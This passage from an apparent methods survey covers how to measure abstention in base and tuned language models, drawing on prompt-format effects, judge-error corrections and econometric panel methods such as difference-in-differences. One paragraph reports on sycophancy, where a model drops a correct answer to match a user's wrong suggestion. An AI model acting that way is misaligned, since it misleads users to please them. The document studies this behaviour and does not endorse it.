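A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50% and a penalty of 3 gives 75%. Wang and colleagues stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt, and neither the models' stated confidence nor their abstention rates changed much. The models kept answering almost everything, even at penalties where, under the formula, they should have abstained widely. Models do not seem to set the threshold by weighing penalties, so it is best treated as a summary of which questions a model declines.

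Benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions can also separate a model's threshold for abstaining from its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, removed the right option from half of their multiple-choice questions and always offered "I don't know/None of the above". On questions about Carnatic music, a warning about the consequences of wrong answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate from 20% to 34%. Their figures imply that the rate rose from 33% to 51% on unanswerable questions and from about 8% to 17% on answerable ones. In the standard model of signal detection, where confidence on each kind of question follows a bell curve of the same width, the two curves are 0.97 standard deviations apart both with and without the warning. The warning therefore seems to have shifted the threshold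 without changing the model's ability to tell the questions apart.

Current models also differ more in their threshold for abstaining than in their ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. On questions that included the right option, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. When a wrong option replaced the right one, every model abstained more, but the increases were modest, and only two were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparing abstention rates on answerable questions alone would mostly rank these models by how readily they decline to answer.

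The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that the model adopts the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as its own answer's lead. A tuned model may therefore change its answers less often because it starts with larger leads. They sort questions into fifths by lead and compare models' responses within each fifth. A study of abstention could likewise compare base and tuned models at equal confidence, but would need more questions to fill every group.

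### Chat template or plain text

Developers train chatbots on text in a *chat template*, a set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Most base models have seen little or no text in this format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used plain text for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, and the template for the tuned version. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of tuning with that of the template.

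Giving both models the same plain text removes that difference. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models, then repeated the test with the chat template as a check. The tuned model agreed better with a reference ranking at every size in both formats, but the template made the measured margins much larger for the tuned 3B and 7B models. Shapira and colleagues tried both formats on both kinds of model. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted human choices better in 9.7 times as many pairs as the tuned model did. The ratio was 5.0 with plain text for both and 5.3 with the template for both. The base model therefore did better in 91%, 83% and 84% of pairs, so format explains a small part of the result and the weights explain most of it. Testing both formats doubles the number of runs, and one combination of model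 and format may go untested because some base models cannot use the template.

A *scaffold*, a fixed set of worked examples placed before each question, helps base models reply in the required form. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, put the same six examples in front of seven base models and their tuned versions, then asked whether texts fitted various definitions. Every base model gave at least 99% of its probability to "yes" or "no". But the scaffold also changed the tuned models' results. With it, the tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored lower than the tuned Qwen2.5-7B on an ability test, although it scored higher in chat format. The study's wider analysis classifies concepts by how well increasingly able models convey them. Adding the base models changed 319 of these classifications, while instead adding the tuned models' results in the scaffold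 format changed 430, so a change of format can evidently matter as much as the absence of tuning.

Scaffolds do not always work. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that six of eight base models scored zero on a tool-use benchmark without a specially written prompt. The other two, both Qwen3.5 base models, could already produce correctly formatted tool calls. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the Gemma 2 9B base model by 20 to 54 points, but the model wrote the numbered steps the experiment needed in at most 22% of cases. A researcher who saw only the accuracy figures would wrongly think the formats were well matched.

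For short answers, it is often enough to fix the point at which the answer begins. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick, gave base models two examples followed by "A:", and began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: ". This is a drawback for models that normally reason before answering. Qwen3-0.6B starts with its reasoning marker more than 99.9% of the time, so reasoning was switched off, and the results may not apply to the model as people use it. Yao and colleagues also ended every prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the option letters. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, which hides any tendency to write something else. As a check, they let the models continue writing, and found that Mistral's base model wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on some datasets.

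None of these experiments measured abstention, which a scaffold could affect directly. If all six examples contain answers, a base model will probably answer every question. If three of them contain "I don't know" instead, it may decline about half by copying the pattern. A researcher can test for this by varying the number of abstentions among the examples while keeping the questions the same. If the base model's abstention rate changes with that number, the rate reflects the prompt more than the weights.

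### Offering "I don't know" as an option

Tuned models are very sensitive to whether the prompt mentions abstaining. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as a third choice to true/false logic questions that all had definite answers. Three commercial models then abstained on an average of 34.5% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. A meaningless third choice such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options made little difference.

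When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models answered about 66% of the questions they had previously declined correctly. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflected a bias and not an inability to answer. But guessing gives 50% on true/false questions, so the figure is less striking than it looks. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about a third of the answers. If they were about 66% confident in every answer, a rule of abstaining below 70% confidence would have produced the same abstentions. The experiment does establish that the option changes which questions a model declines while its knowledge stays the same.

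Wording has an even larger effect on open questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve tuned checkpoints from four open families on short factual questions. When told to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, the models abstained on 55% of questions when given permission to abstain but no threshold, and on 9% when asked for a short reply. Effects this large could easily hide a difference between two checkpoints.

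Moon tested no base models, so the line's effect on them is unknown. Ling and colleagues gave the "Unknown" option to base and tuned versions of Gemma 4, and in the smaller sizes the tuned versions chose it more often. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for avoidance, but they measured how often a model fails to answer when it isn't offered a way to abstain, so the two results don't contradict each other. A study should test both checkpoints with and without the option. With two prompt formats, that makes four runs per checkpoint, or five with a run in which the model must answer everything.

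### Errors made by the judge

Researchers usually have another language model, the judge, sort the thousands of responses. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, describes each response in its judge's instructions as coming from "an LLM assistant". The instructions count "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, and remarks on faults in the user's question as abstention. They suit a chatbot's replies, but a base model may drift into discussing the question or stop before reaching an answer, and a judge could mistake either for abstention.

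Two numbers describe such errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real abstentions that the judge marks as abstentions, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other responses that it wrongly marks as abstentions. Then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that a base model and its tuned version both abstain on 10% of questions and that the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its false-positive rate is 25% on the base model's text and 5% on the tuned model's. The observed rates are

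base: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 31.5%

tuned: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5%

Abstention appears to fall by 18 points although it has not changed. Adding more questions would make this wrong figure more precise but would not correct it.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models. Here it gives a rate of 10% for both the base model (6.5/65) and the tuned one (8.5/85). The correction works only with separate error rates for each model. If the average false-positive rate of 15% were used for both, the corrected rates would be 22%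 and −2%, and the false gap would grow from 18 points to 24.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data when two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points. Another method, which used separate hand-labelled answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points. The judges were grading correctness, but the same formula applies to abstention.

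Estimating error rates separately for the base and tuned models doubles the hand labelling. In the worked case, labelling 200 base responses that are not abstentions would estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which becomes about 4 points in the base model's abstention rate after the correction. Detecting a real change of 5 points would take many more labelled responses. Labelling also cannot be fully blind, because labellers can often recognise a base model's text.

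Replacing the judge with a search for set phrases creates a different bias. Moon compared the two methods on a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The judge counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, while a search of the first sentence for abstention phrases counted 1%. On a random sample of replies from the main experiment, the judge agreed with hand labels far more often than the phrase search did. Cutting off a base model's text after its first line spares the judge most of the rambling, but it can likewise miss a genuine abstention that comes later.

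## Difference-in-differences and fixed effects on a grid of models

A researcher who has measured how often a behaviour occurs in base and tuned models can arrange the rates in a grid, with model size on one axis and training stage on the other. Economists often work with similar data, called panels, which follow states, firms or people over several periods. They estimate the effect of a law or a subsidy by comparing how much different groups changed. Their best-known method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. It only partly applies to language models, because most model families include tuned versions at every size, which leaves no untreated group.

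Take an invented family, A, with two sizes. Its four models abstain on these shares of the same 1,000 questions:

| | Base | Tuned | Change with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Large | 40% | 10% | −30 points |
| Change with size | −20 points | −10 points | |

Abstention falls by 50 points from the small base model to the large tuned one. Each way of subtracting these four numbers from one another measures something different.

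### Potential outcomes

Let Y_f(s, t) be the abstention rate that family f would show at size s after training stage t, with everything else about its training unchanged. Statisticians call such quantities *potential outcomes*. Each belongs to one combination of treatments, whether or not anyone has tried that combination, and a causal effect is the difference between two of them. For family A's large model, the effect of tuning is

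Y_A(large, tuned) − Y_A(large, base) = 10 − 40 = −30 points

In social science, one of the two terms is usually missing. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Nobody can observe how many people in those states would have had insurance in the same year without the expansion, so researchers estimate it from states that did not expand. They can't use the previous year's figure instead, because the economy and much else may have changed since.

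A language model's weights, by contrast, change only when someone trains them. The base checkpoint still behaves as it did before tuning, so it shows how the model would behave without tuning, and the paired difference needs no comparison group. This holds only if the tuned model was trained from that base checkpoint and both are tested in the same way.

The −30 points are the effect of tuning as a whole. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports how ten public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models differ on measures of their internal structure. The changes varied in direction across pairs, and comparing the pairs could not identify which part of tuning had caused them. To find out, the researchers held the base model fixed and varied supervised fine-tuning and reward optimisation separately.

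No released checkpoint can serve as the counterfactual for size. The developer trained the small and large base models in separate runs, so the difference between their rates of 60% and 40% equals the effect of size only if the runs differed in nothing but parameter count.

### Fixed effects for base models

With several families, the usual tool is a regression that gives every base model its own intercept, called a fixed effect:

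Y_fst = α_fs + β·T_t + γ·(L_s × T_t) + ε_fst

Here Y_fst is the measured rate, T_t is 1 for tuned models and 0 for base models, L_s is 1 for large models and 0 for small ones, and ε_fst is the residual. The intercept α_fs absorbs everything a base model shares with its tuned version, including architecture, pretraining text, number of tokens and any distillation. β is the effect of tuning on small models, and γ is how much that effect differs in large ones. For family A alone, the equation fits exactly, with intercepts of 60 and 40, β = −40 and γ = +10.

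The intercepts also absorb the effect of size. A tuned model is the same size as its base model, so changes within pairs can't be used to estimate the effect of size by itself. Comparing the two intercepts still gives the 20-point gap, but that gap includes the effects of every other difference between the two base models.

Gaps in the grid can reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose another developer releases only a small model, and tuning lowers its abstention by 10 points. The average change among small models is now −25 points, while the only large model, from family A, still changes by −30. The regression then gives γ = −5, although nothing about family A has changed. Giving each family its own tuning effect (β_f in place of β) returns the estimate to +10, because the family with one size no longer contributes to it.

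Families do seem to differ in this respect. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and tuned coding models problem by problem. In Qwen2.5-Coder the two versions differed significantly on most benchmarks at most sizes, while in DeepSeek-Coder the evidence of a difference weakened as the models grew. Statistical significance is a poor measure of effect size, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from one family's interaction.

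### What the difference of differences measures

For family A, the difference-in-differences estimate is

(10 − 40) − (20 − 60) = −30 + 40 = +10 points

This 10-point difference is the interaction between tuning and size, not the effect of either one. Tuning lowered abstention by 10 points less in the large model than in the small one. Equivalently, the larger size lowered abstention by 10 points less after tuning than before it.

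Standard difference-in-differences uses the change in an untreated group to show how the treated group would have changed without treatment. Here both models have been treated. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024) study this arrangement in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* and find that some published work describes it as ordinary difference-in-differences. Their main example is a study of China's Great Famine of 1958 to 1961, which affected every county. The study found that mortality rose less in counties with more social capital, measured by the density of genealogy books.

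Xu and colleagues distinguish two readings of such a result. *Effect modification* is the descriptive claim that the famine raised mortality less in counties with high social capital. *Causal moderation* is the claim that giving a county more social capital would have reduced the famine's effect there. The usual assumptions of difference-in-differences are enough for effect modification, but causal moderation also requires that counties with high and low social capital differ in nothing else that affects the change in mortality, such as income or quality of government. Xu and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable.

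Here size corresponds to social capital and tuning to the famine, so family A's +10 points are effect modification, meaning that the effect of tuning differed between the small and large models. We can't conclude that the extra parameters weakened the effect, because the developer may have used different preference data for the large model, or trained the small model on the large one's answers. Either could have produced the 10 points.

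The subtraction removes measurement errors that are the same at both sizes. Suppose the judge mistakes rambling for abstention in 10% of each base model's responses. The true base rates are then 50% for the small model and 30% for the large one, and tuning lowered abstention by 30 and 20 points. Both paired differences were 10 points too large, but the interaction is still +10. But if the small base model rambles more than the large one, and the errors are 15 and 5 points, the true base rates are 45% and 35%. Tuning then lowered both by 25 points, and there was no interaction.

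### Dividing the fall between size and tuning

Because size and tuning interact, the share of the 50-point fall attributed to size depends on which change is counted first. If size is counted first, moving from the small base model to the large one accounts for 20 points, and tuning the large model accounts for the other 30. If tuning is counted first, tuning the small model accounts for 40 points, and moving to the large tuned model accounts for 10. Both splits are correct, and their figures for size differ by the interaction.

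Averaging over both orders gives 15 points for size and 35 for tuning. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. In factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once, the 15 points would be called the main effect of size. The average is convenient when only one number can be reported, but size does not lower abstention by 15 points at either stage. Someone choosing between the two tuned models needs the 10-point effect, and someone asking what larger pretraining runs do before tuning needs the 20-point effect. It is better to report both orders along with the average.

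Even the separate figures depend on "tuned" meaning the same amount of tuning at both sizes. *A Universal Framework for Factorial Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types* (2025) warns that a contrast between high and low levels of one factor may also reflect variation in the other. This applies to the BLOOMZ models, which received unequal amounts of tuning.

Adding training data as a third factor expands the grid to eight cells and gives six possible orders for counting the factors' contributions. Released models rarely fill all eight cells, because a developer that changes its training data usually changes its tuning in the same release.

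### Percentages and log-odds

The interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. The *odds* of abstention are p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. For family A they are:

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.667 | 0.111 |

Tuning divides the odds by 6 at both sizes, and moving to the larger model multiplies them by 4/9 at both stages. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), tuning subtracts 1.79 and moving to the larger model subtracts 0.81. The interaction is zero, so the order of counting no longer matters. Size accounts for 31% of the total change in log-odds.

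If the large tuned model abstained on 8% of questions instead of 10%, the interaction would have opposite signs under the two measures. In percentage points it would be (8 − 40) − (20 − 60) = +8, which means tuning reduces abstention less in the large model. In log-odds it would be −0.25, which means tuning reduces it more. The reduction is also larger in the large model when measured as a ratio, even with the original numbers, since tuning cuts the small model's rate to a third and the large model's to a quarter.

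Percentages are useful for measuring how many more questions a model will attempt, but log-odds can be better for studying mechanisms. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below a threshold, and its confidence across questions follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Lowering the threshold by a fixed amount then lowers the log-odds of abstention by a fixed amount, whatever the starting rate. If confidence is equally spread out in both model sizes, moving both thresholds equally gives an interaction of zero in log-odds.

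Percentages also cannot fall below zero. If tuning lowered every model's abstention rate by 40 points, a base model that abstained on 35% of questions would end up at −5%.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, use impossible values of this kind to test whether the scale used to measure the outcome matters. Difference-in-differences assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the treated group, if untreated, would have changed by as much as the untreated group did. They prove that this can hold on every measurement scale in essentially three cases: treatment is as good as random, the untreated outcomes do not change over time, or the population is a mixture of these two kinds. In a study of minimum wages between 2007 and 2015, assuming parallel trends across the whole wage distribution implied a negative share of people earning roughly $5 to $7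 an hour, so they could reject the hypothesis that the choice of scale did not matter. They found no such contradiction when they started from 2010 instead.

A base model and its tuned version fall under the second case. Without tuning, the weights would not have changed, so parallel trends holds whatever scale the outcome is measured on, and only the interaction depends on that measurement scale.

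Roth and Sant'Anna's result also has an exception for binary outcomes. If each observation records whether a model declined a single question, relabelling the two values cannot change whether trends are parallel. The problem returns when an analyst calculates a rate for each model and must choose between comparing the rates and comparing their log-odds.

The choice affects published results. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of three models. The outcome is semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between a model's responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. In log-odds, the slope of diversity against the model's uncertainty per token was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones, so the paper reports that tuning nearly triples the sensitivity of diversity to uncertainty.

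Multiplying such a slope by p(1 − p), where p is now the diversity, converts it to the original scale. With invented diversities of 0.5 for base models and 0.1 for tuned models, the converted slopes would be 0.17 and 0.18, so the tripling found in log-odds need not hold for diversity itself. Cheng and colleagues describe their framework as descriptive, not causal.

### Four assumptions and what would break them

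Successive releases can provide a real control group. Suppose that family A's developer adds examples of "I don't know" to the tuning data for its second release, while the developer of another family, B, does not. The abstention rate rises from 10% to 13% in A's large tuned model and falls from 12% to 10% in B's. If A's rate would otherwise have fallen by 2 points, as B's did, it would now be 8%, so the estimated effect of the new examples is +5 points.

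This calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the new examples the two families' rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The assumption would fail if A's developer had also pretrained its second release on much more text, since the extra text might let the model answer more questions and so abstain less. Developers often change many things between releases, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the change in an untreated family is seldom a convincing estimate of how the treated one would have changed without the new examples.

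The second requirement is *no anticipation*: a treatment must have no effect before it starts. States may violate this by acting early on a law they expect. A model can't anticipate fine-tuning, but its developer can cause much the same problem by putting instruction data into pretraining. Suppose such data had already lowered the large base model's abstention in the grid from 50% to 40% and left the small one's at 60%. The total effect of tuning-style data would then be −40 points at both sizes, and the interaction of +10 points would arise only because part of the effect on the large model came before fine-tuning.

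Potential-outcome notation also assumes *no interference*, meaning that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Distillation violates this assumption within a family when the small model is trained on the tuned large model's responses. Interference between families is harder to spot. If B's developer trained its second release partly on A's outputs, B may have acquired some of A's new tendency to abstain. If B's abstention rate would otherwise have fallen to 8% instead of 10%, the true effect in A is +7 points, and the estimate of +5 is too low because the control group received part of the treatment.

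Finally, the treatment must be a single, well-defined intervention. "Added examples of abstention" could mean a few hundred handwritten refusals or a large set built from the model's own errors. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026), which covers policies that share a label but differ between states, calls this treatment coarsening. Pooling several model families gives an average effect over the versions their developers used, and a new developer's version may have quite a different effect.

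### Why sizes are not time periods

The models in a family that runs from 1 to 70 billion parameters are separate models, not one model observed as it grows. The developer starts each from its own random weights or, in some families, cuts the small one out of the large one, so the small model comes later. Sizes therefore can't be treated as periods or read as a trend over time, because no event between 8 and 70 billion parameters separates a before from an after. A fixed effect for the family removes only what is the same at every size, so it doesn't remove the effects of token counts and teacher models, which often differ between sizes.

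Training stages are ordered in time, since the tuned model develops from the base model. But a typical family has only two stages, too few for the usual check on parallel trends. Economists usually look at several periods before the treatment for a *pre-trend*, meaning that the two groups were already moving apart. This requires at least two untreated observations of each unit, and most developers release only one base checkpoint per size. Where earlier pretraining checkpoints exist, as for OLMo and Pythia, they show how abstention changed during pretraining. Without tuning, however, the weights would have stayed fixed after pretraining, so any such trend would have stopped there.

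A pre-trend test makes more sense across releases, if both families have existed for long enough, but it is still weak evidence. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often lack the power to detect a difference that matters, and that reporting only the comparisons that pass introduces its own bias. With two or three earlier releases, almost any pair of families would pass. Roth and Sant'Anna add that parallel movement before treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel movement afterwards, and that several scales for measuring the outcome can fit the earlier periods equally well.

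The method works better inside a single training run, which has many units (pieces of text) and thousands of periods (training steps), as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) show in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*.

### Families that adopt a practice at different times

Developers copy one another's methods, but not all at once. Suppose that B's developer adds examples of abstention one release after A's. The rates for the large tuned models are:

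| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which adds the examples in release 2 | 10% | 13% | 26% |
| B, which adds them in release 3 | 12% | 10% | 13% |

These figures assume that each family would otherwise have fallen by 2 points per release. The examples raise abstention by 5 points in the first release that has them and by 20 in the second, perhaps because the developer writes more of them. Every effect is positive. The standard regression for such data has a fixed effect for each family and another for each release, hence the name *two-way fixed effects*:

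Y_fr = α_f + φ_r + β·D_fr + ε_fr

where r is the release and D_fr is 1 if family f has adopted the practice by then. Fitted to the six numbers, it gives β = −2.5, as if the examples had lowered abstention.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explains this by proving that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. Here there are two, and they get equal weight. From release 1 to 2, A rises by 3 points while B, still untreated, falls by 2, which gives +5. From release 2 to 3, B rises by 3 points while A rises by 13, which gives −10.

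The problem is the comparison from release 2 to 3. It uses A as the control group although A has already adopted the practice, so it subtracts the growth in A's treatment effect. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden". These comparisons would not bias the estimate if the effect stayed constant after adoption, a condition Goodman-Bacon gives for a causal interpretation.

The remedy is to choose the comparisons explicitly. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of units that adopted at the same time and for each later period:

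effect at release r for families that adopted at release g = (their change from release g − 1 to r) − (the same change in families that have not adopted by r)

With A and B alone, this gives only the effect on A in release 2, which is +5, because no untreated family remains by release 3. Suppose a third family, C, never adopts the practice and has rates of 9%, 7% and 5%. With C as the comparison, the effect on A in release 3 is (26 − 10) − (5 − 9) = 20 points, and the effect on B is (13 − 10) − (5 − 7) = 5 points. The average of all three effects is 10. The two-way regression on the same nine numbers gives 5, because it puts no weight on A's 20-point effect in release 3. Adding C corrects the sign of the regression estimate, but the estimate is still half the true average.

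Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers and check how often the choice of estimator matters in practice. Switching from two-way fixed effects to modern estimators changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons. Much of this was noise, and Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. The modern estimators were less precise, with standard errors 9% to 40% larger on average.

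*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) followed the same procedure for two business journals and found more disagreement, with the sign changing in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. The changes were concentrated in panels where units enter and leave, in designs where every unit eventually receives the treatment, and in a few papers.

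Panels of language models tend to have both of these features. Developers drop sizes and start new families, and few recent chat models lack widespread practices such as preference tuning. Hull's reassuring figures may also not apply to such panels, because the comparisons exclude any design with fewer than ten effective clusters or with more than a quarter of the data in one cluster. If clusters are model families, that would exclude many studies of released models.

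Two-way fixed effects still gives a sensible average effect when all treated units start treatment at the same time, even if their effects differ (*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, 2023). It is also likely to be unbiased, and more precise than the alternatives, if the effect develops in the same way in early and late adopters (*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?*, 2025). The effect is unlikely to develop in the same way when developers each write their own tuning data, especially if late adopters begin with a recipe that others have already refined.

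### Bounds and synthetic comparisons

An analyst who doubts parallel trends can ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a method for this, which measures the worst divergence between the groups before treatment and assumes that the divergence afterwards was at most M times as large. Suppose that A and B each had an earlier release, and that A's abstention rose by 2 points more than B's between it and release 1. The estimated effect in release 2 was +5. With M = 1 the true effect lies between 3 and 7 points, and with M = 2 between 1 and 9. Only when M exceeds 2.5 does the range include zero. (These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.)

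The method needs at least one earlier change to calibrate M, so it cannot work on a grid with only a base and a tuned stage. An analyst can still set the bound by judgement. If differences between the recipes for family A's two sizes could account for up to 5 points in either direction, the part of the +10 interaction due to size lies between 5 and 15. This range is no more reliable than the 5-point guess, but stating the guess lets readers dispute it.

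*Synthetic control*, popularised by Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller, is an alternative when no single family makes a good comparison. The analyst takes a weighted average of untreated units, choosing weights that make the average closely follow the treated unit before treatment, then uses that average as the counterfactual after treatment. *Do We Exploit all Information for Counterfactual Analysis?* (2020) describes the general idea as learning the relationship between treated and untreated units from the pre-treatment periods alone.

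To estimate the effect for family A in release 2, a mixture of one third B and two thirds C matches A perfectly in the earlier release, since 12/3 + 2 × 9/3 = 10. In release 2 the mixture is at 8%, which again gives an effect of +5 points. The perfect fit is no evidence that the mixture is a good comparison, because it rests on one earlier release, and some mixture of B and C can match any number between 9 and 12. The method becomes convincing when the weighted average follows the treated unit through many ups and downs before the treatment, but few model families have had enough releases for that.

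The weights on the other families may also stop being valid when the treatment begins. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) allows for treatments that change how strongly a unit responds to shocks that affect every unit. For model families, such a shock might be a new public dataset that most developers start using. A developer that has begun to filter its data for overconfident answers may gain more or less from that dataset than the mixture of other families would suggest.

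### Inference from a handful of families

With 1,000 questions per model, sampling error in the grid is fairly small. If each model had its own random set of questions, the standard error of the interaction would be 2.7 points, and its 95% interval would run from about 5 to 15 points. Using the same questions for all four models usually narrows the interval. The interval covers how these four models would do on more questions of the same kind, but not how size and tuning affect other model families.

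The unit of analysis for that is the family. Suppose four families have interactions of +10, +2, −4 and +8 points. Their mean is +4, and the 95% interval from a t-test is −6 to +14. Asking each model 100,000 questions would barely change this interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between families. Counting each checkpoint as a separate case would make the interval too narrow, because models in one family share data, staff and often a teacher model.

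Standard formulas for clustered data assume many treated and untreated clusters, and Roth and colleagues warn that they can perform poorly with few. One alternative is a permutation test. If size and tuning did not interact, each family's interaction would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the analyst can try every combination of signs and count how often the mean is at least as extreme as the observed one. Four families give only 16 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six families, and with exactly six, all the interactions must have the same sign.

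The problem is worse when only one family has adopted a practice. The analyst can pretend that each family in turn was the adopter and check whether the real one stands out, but this takes 20 families to reach a p-value of 0.05. Adding untreated families does little to improve the estimate itself, because it still includes the effects of anything else that happened to the treated family. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) shows formally that, with a fixed number of treated units, the estimator is right on average but does not converge on the true effect as the sample grows.

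Intervals from a few families can be misleading, as a study of speech models shows. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-speech checkpoints from three families on sentences that repeat a word many times. The models got the number of repetitions right less often than they correctly rendered sentences of equal length without the repetition. The gap averaged 75.4 points across families, with a 95% interval of 71.1 to 78.9.

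Borodin and colleagues obtained their intervals by *bootstrapping*: they repeatedly drew new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculated the average each time. With only three families, one draw in 27 contains the lowest family three times. That is more than the 2.5% of draws cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest family's figure to the highest family's. If the three families were independent draws from a wider population, all three would fall on the same side of its median a quarter of the time, and the interval would miss it. Variation within a family was even larger. The gap was 92.1 points in the smaller Qwen3-TTS model and 60.0 in the larger.

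Borodin and colleagues also fitted a model that treats the families as draws from a wider population, and used it to predict the gap in an architecture they had not yet tested. The prediction was 65.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 93.3, which reflects the limits of three families better than the earlier interval does. They then ran the fourth system, CosyVoice 2, and found a gap of 64.4 points. Given the width of the interval, such close agreement is partly luck, but the test was still informative because the fourth system could easily have shown no gap. A study of abstention with four or five families could likewise set one aside and publish a prediction for it before running its models.

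## Natural experiments inside a single training run

Panel methods are better justified within a single pretraining run, with pieces of text as the units, because developers normally shuffle the text before training. Whether the model sees a given passage early or late is therefore random. An outsider who knows the order can treat the shuffle as a random assignment that the developer has already made, which economists call a natural experiment.

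Few developers publish the order of their training data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released it for every model in the family, along with a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a public script rebuilds the batches, so anyone can look up which data a model was trained on at any step.

### Text seen early and text seen late

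Lesci and colleagues used these records to measure memorisation, which they define as the causal effect that training on a passage has on how well the model predicts it. The counterfactual is the same model at the same step, had it not trained on that passage.

They divided the run into blocks of 1,000 steps to match the checkpoints and drew 100 sequences at random from each block. For comparison they took 2,000 sequences from a validation set that EleutherAI had kept out of training. At each checkpoint they recorded every sequence's log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Write Y(g, c) for the average log-likelihood of block g at checkpoint c, and H(c) for that of the held-out text. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, with blocks of text in place of model families, then gives the effect of training on block g at checkpoint c:

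[Y(g, c) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [H(c) − H(g − 1)]

where g − 1 is the last checkpoint before the model sees the block. Suppose that the block's average rises from −4,100 to −4,020 while the held-out average rises from −4,150 to −4,090. General progress accounts for 60 of the 80 points, and memorisation for the other 20.

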